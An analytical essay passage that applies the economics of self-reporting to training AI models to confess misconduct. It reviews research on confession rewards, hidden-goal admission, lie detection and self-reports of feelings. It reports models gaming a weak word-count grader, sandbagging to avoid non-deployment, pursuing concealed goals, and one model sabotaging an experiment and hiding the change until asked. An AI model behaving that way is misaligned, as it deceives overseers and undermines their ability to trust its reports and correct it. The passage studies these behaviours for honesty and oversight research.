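With F = 500 and q = 0.2, the sanction after an admission can be at most 100. If q were 0.02, it could be at most 10. So when investigators rarely discover hidden misconduct, the sanction for admitting it has to be very small.

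A sanction of exactly 100 doesn't make misconduct more attractive, because breaking the rule costs 100 on average whether or not the violator reports it. Self-reporting also saves the authority money. Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies break a rule, and inspectors check one company in five. Without self-reporting, they carry out 200 inspections. If the 300 report themselves, checking one in five of the other 700 takes only 140. Kaplow and Shavell prove that the best scheme with self-reporting always beats the best one without it. They also find that with self-reporting, some checking is worthwhile however much each inspection costs.

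If the sanction after an admission were well below 100, people would still report themselves, but more of them would break the rule. Someone who would gain 80 from breaking it would do so if the sanction were only 50. A legislature that offered leniency to AI developers for reporting that they had lost control of an agent would face the same trade-off.

### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI has tested a way of training models to confess to misconduct, which Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. The model first answers a request, and a grader scores the answer. The model then writes a confession that lists the objectives the answer should have met, explains whether it met them and notes any uncertainties. A judge scores the confession only for honesty. The model keeps its reward for the original answer even if it confesses to cheating, so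 in Kaplow and Shavell's terms r is zero, and the condition holds however small q is.

The judge doesn't have to be very good. Barak and colleagues give the example of a model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader with a cheat. Cheating earns the higher reward on average. Suppose the judge of the confession is just as easy to fool and believes a false denial half the time. Honesty still earns more if the judge accepts an honest admission more than half the time. If h is the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission and d is the chance that it accepts a false denial, honesty pays when

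h > d

This result holds only if the model keeps the task reward. The table assumes that the model has already cheated successfully, that the task and the confession are each worth 1, and that h = 0.9 and d = 0.5.

| | Average reward for an honest admission | Average reward for a false denial |
|---|---|---|
| Model keeps the task reward | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Model loses the task reward if it admits cheating | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

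If the model did lose its task reward by admitting misconduct, honesty would be the better strategy only if the reward for confessing were more than 2.5 times the task reward.

Barak and colleagues expect h to exceed d because telling the truth is easier than constructing a convincing lie. A model that cheated deliberately can point to the evidence, and a judge can check one named fault more easily than search an answer for every possible fault. This reasoning is plausible for a rigged programming test, but less so for a claim about why the model did something, because the judge may have nothing to check that claim against.

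### What confession training achieved

The researchers tested the idea with a deliberately weak grader. They asked a model to write texts whose sentences had set lengths, such as a letter that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The grader, which was bad at counting, scored both the answers and the confessions. During training, the writing model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The grader became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule, but the confessions became more accurate, until almost every such answer came with an admission.

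This supports the inequality for a fault that is easy to point out and confirm. However, the researchers didn't repeat the training without the confession reward, so some of the improvement may have come from the model getting better at recognising its own trick.

In tests of other kinds of misbehaviour, Barak and colleagues also compared the model's confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit that the misbehaviour had made it fail an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure. But the tests gave the model more reason to misbehave than to lie about it afterwards. A model that had never tried to hide anything would also have improved if it simply wrote more thorough reports.

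In one test for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, the confessions seemed to get worse after training. The researchers told the model that the developer wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. The trained model was less likely to make a full confession when it had sandbagged. When the researchers read the confessions, they found that most of the apparent failures were borderline cases, in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

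The omission is more serious than "borderline" suggests, because a developer that learns only that the answers were wrong may conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability that it is hiding. A judge can tell whether an answer is wrong much more easily than why the model gave it, so rewarding honesty may do little to reveal motives.

Models were also more likely to leave out a failure when they had been confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. Incentives can only get experts to reveal what they know, and a confused model may not know that it has failed, so confessions are better suited to detecting deliberate misconduct than mistakes.

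Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions reveal misconduct but don't prevent it. Since the model keeps the reward for successful cheating, training can still reinforce it, as it did with the word counts. A developer can use the confessions to find and repair the faulty grader. But if the developer deducts points for what the model confesses, training will again reward concealment.

Confessions also have a fixed structure, so they may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, may reveal some of these. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers had a monitor use either the confession or the chain of thought to detect influences such as a hint or a bias. The monitor often did worse with the confession, although confessions helped in some cases. Confessions may have a greater advantage if future models reason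 in ways that people can't read.

### Training models to admit what they are hiding

Other researchers have made models' reports more honest by training the models to imitate examples, without any penalty for lying. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model gave a false answer in half of the conversations, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct.

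The researchers then gave the model tasks that each included a goal it was told to keep secret. In one task, it had to arrange flights for visitors while booking only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. In another, it had to send a user's location to an outside email address.

Before the training, the model never admitted to a secret goal when the researchers asked directly. Afterwards it nearly always did, and it falsely claimed to have one in no more than 1 per cent of cases. When questioned further, it revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task. It pursued its secret goals about as successfully as before the training.

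Part of this apparent honesty may be disobedience, because the model could admit its goal only by breaking an instruction to conceal it. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, the model followed the developer's 61 per cent of the time after training, down from 72 per cent before. Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main reason for the admissions, but say that future tests should separate the two effects. The goals were also written in the model's instructions, and a model might be unable to describe a goal it had picked up during training.

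The training's effect depended on what the model believed. The researchers repeated the training with difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong. Most of the effect on secret goals disappeared when they taught the model to call those answers wrong, but much of it returned when they taught the model to call them right, as it apparently believed. The truth standard that Evans and colleagues propose may therefore suit a regulator better than someone training a model to be honest.

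The method can also make a model much less accurate. In a 2026 follow-up study, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that GPT-4.1 trained with the original version got 43 per cent of a set of factual questions wrong, compared with 9 per cent for the untrained model. Training the model to admit its own real mistakes instead of invented ones reduced the error rate to 11 per cent, but the honesty carried over much less well to secret goals. The researchers tested possible explanations and found little conclusive evidence for any of them. All their results come from one model.

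Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the original method suits auditing but not a model that the public will use. Li and colleagues tried such an audit by having the trained model answer questions about tasks that the ordinary model had carried out. The trained model detected secret goals slightly less well and revealed fewer details, and a prepared cover story misled it more easily. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* takes a related approach by training agents to send a warning signal when they behave deceptively.

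### Lies that remain and lies that detectors miss

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared ways to make models more honest and to detect their lies in five settings where versions of Claude often lied. In one, the researchers had trained the model to follow coded instructions and deny knowing about them. Training on unrelated examples of honesty raised the average share of honest responses from 27 to 52 per cent. Adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65 per cent.

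About a third of the responses were therefore still dishonest. But the researchers chose settings that produce lies, so models probably lie much less often in ordinary use. Training the model to adopt a separate, honest personality worked less well than simpler methods. This is a reason to be cautious about confession training, which relies on a model confessing honestly even if its answer was dishonest.

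Better lie detectors could raise q. When Wang and colleagues asked models to judge their own statements, the models rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement 82 per cent of the time, on average. Using a model trained for honesty as the judge raised this to 88 per cent. A grader would still have to choose between missing many lies and penalising many honest statements.

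Such results are hard to interpret unless the test model is really lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) points out that a fair test needs a model that believes the opposite of what it says, and shows that existing test models often don't meet this requirement. When a detector seems to miss a lie, the model may believe what it said.

Even an accurate lie detector can miss concealment because, as Anthropic notes, it scores only what a model asserts, and a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false. In one case Anthropic describes, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged an AI experiment it objected to by replacing important values with zeros and letting the run appear successful. It disclosed the change only when asked directly. Several other models made changes without permission but disclosed them. A developer should therefore ask an agent directly whether it made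 any unauthorised changes, so that hiding one would require a false statement.

### Feelings and preferences

When a model reports that it is in pain or would prefer not to do a task, nobody has an accepted way to establish whether the report is false. The detection probability, q, is therefore close to zero, and so is the expected penalty, qF, for any realistic penalty F. A scoring rule doesn't help either, because there is no outcome to compare with the report.

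Graders can still influence what a model says about its feelings. If they mark down every claim to have feelings, the model will learn to deny having any, whether or not it does. If they prefer warm, humanlike answers, it may learn to claim feelings. Both cases lead to pooling, because models with and without feelings would say the same thing. A standard that judges statements by their truth, like the one Evans and colleagues propose, doesn't solve the problem, because an adjudicator wouldn't know whether the model has feelings.

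Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, suggest that a developer first train a model to answer many questions about itself that researchers can check, such as how likely it is to answer a given question correctly. They hope the model would learn to examine its own internal states and could then use this ability to answer questions about pain or desire. The developer would also have to stop the model from repeating what people say about their feelings, and remove any incentive to give a particular answer.

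Perez and Long propose several checks on the result. A model should give consistent answers across contexts, similar models should give similar answers, and the answers should withstand contrary evidence. A model that had learned a consistent script might pass all these checks. Evidence from inside the model would be stronger. Researchers could look for an internal state plausibly related to pain, such as a prediction of future reward, and test whether it helped cause the report.

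This could raise q above zero, but only among people who agree on which internal states amount to pain. Someone who believes that only living organisms can be conscious would reject the report whatever the researchers found. Perez and Long are not confident that their method would make self-reports reliable, and they note that the training might change the states it was meant to reveal.

Later experiments give some support to the idea that models can learn about themselves. According to Li and colleagues, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to write insecure code could describe their code as insecure. Li and colleagues also found that honesty about one subject can carry over to another, from factual errors to secret goals. But researchers could check the answers in both cases, and Chaurasia and colleagues found that changing the source of the wrong answers removed much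 of the effect. These results don't show that the honesty would extend to feelings, where nobody can check the answers.

A penalty could still help make the developer's own account of the training credible. Investigators can determine from training records and staff testimony whether a developer rewarded its model for denying feelings. If the developer did, the model's denial is not evidence that the model has no feelings.
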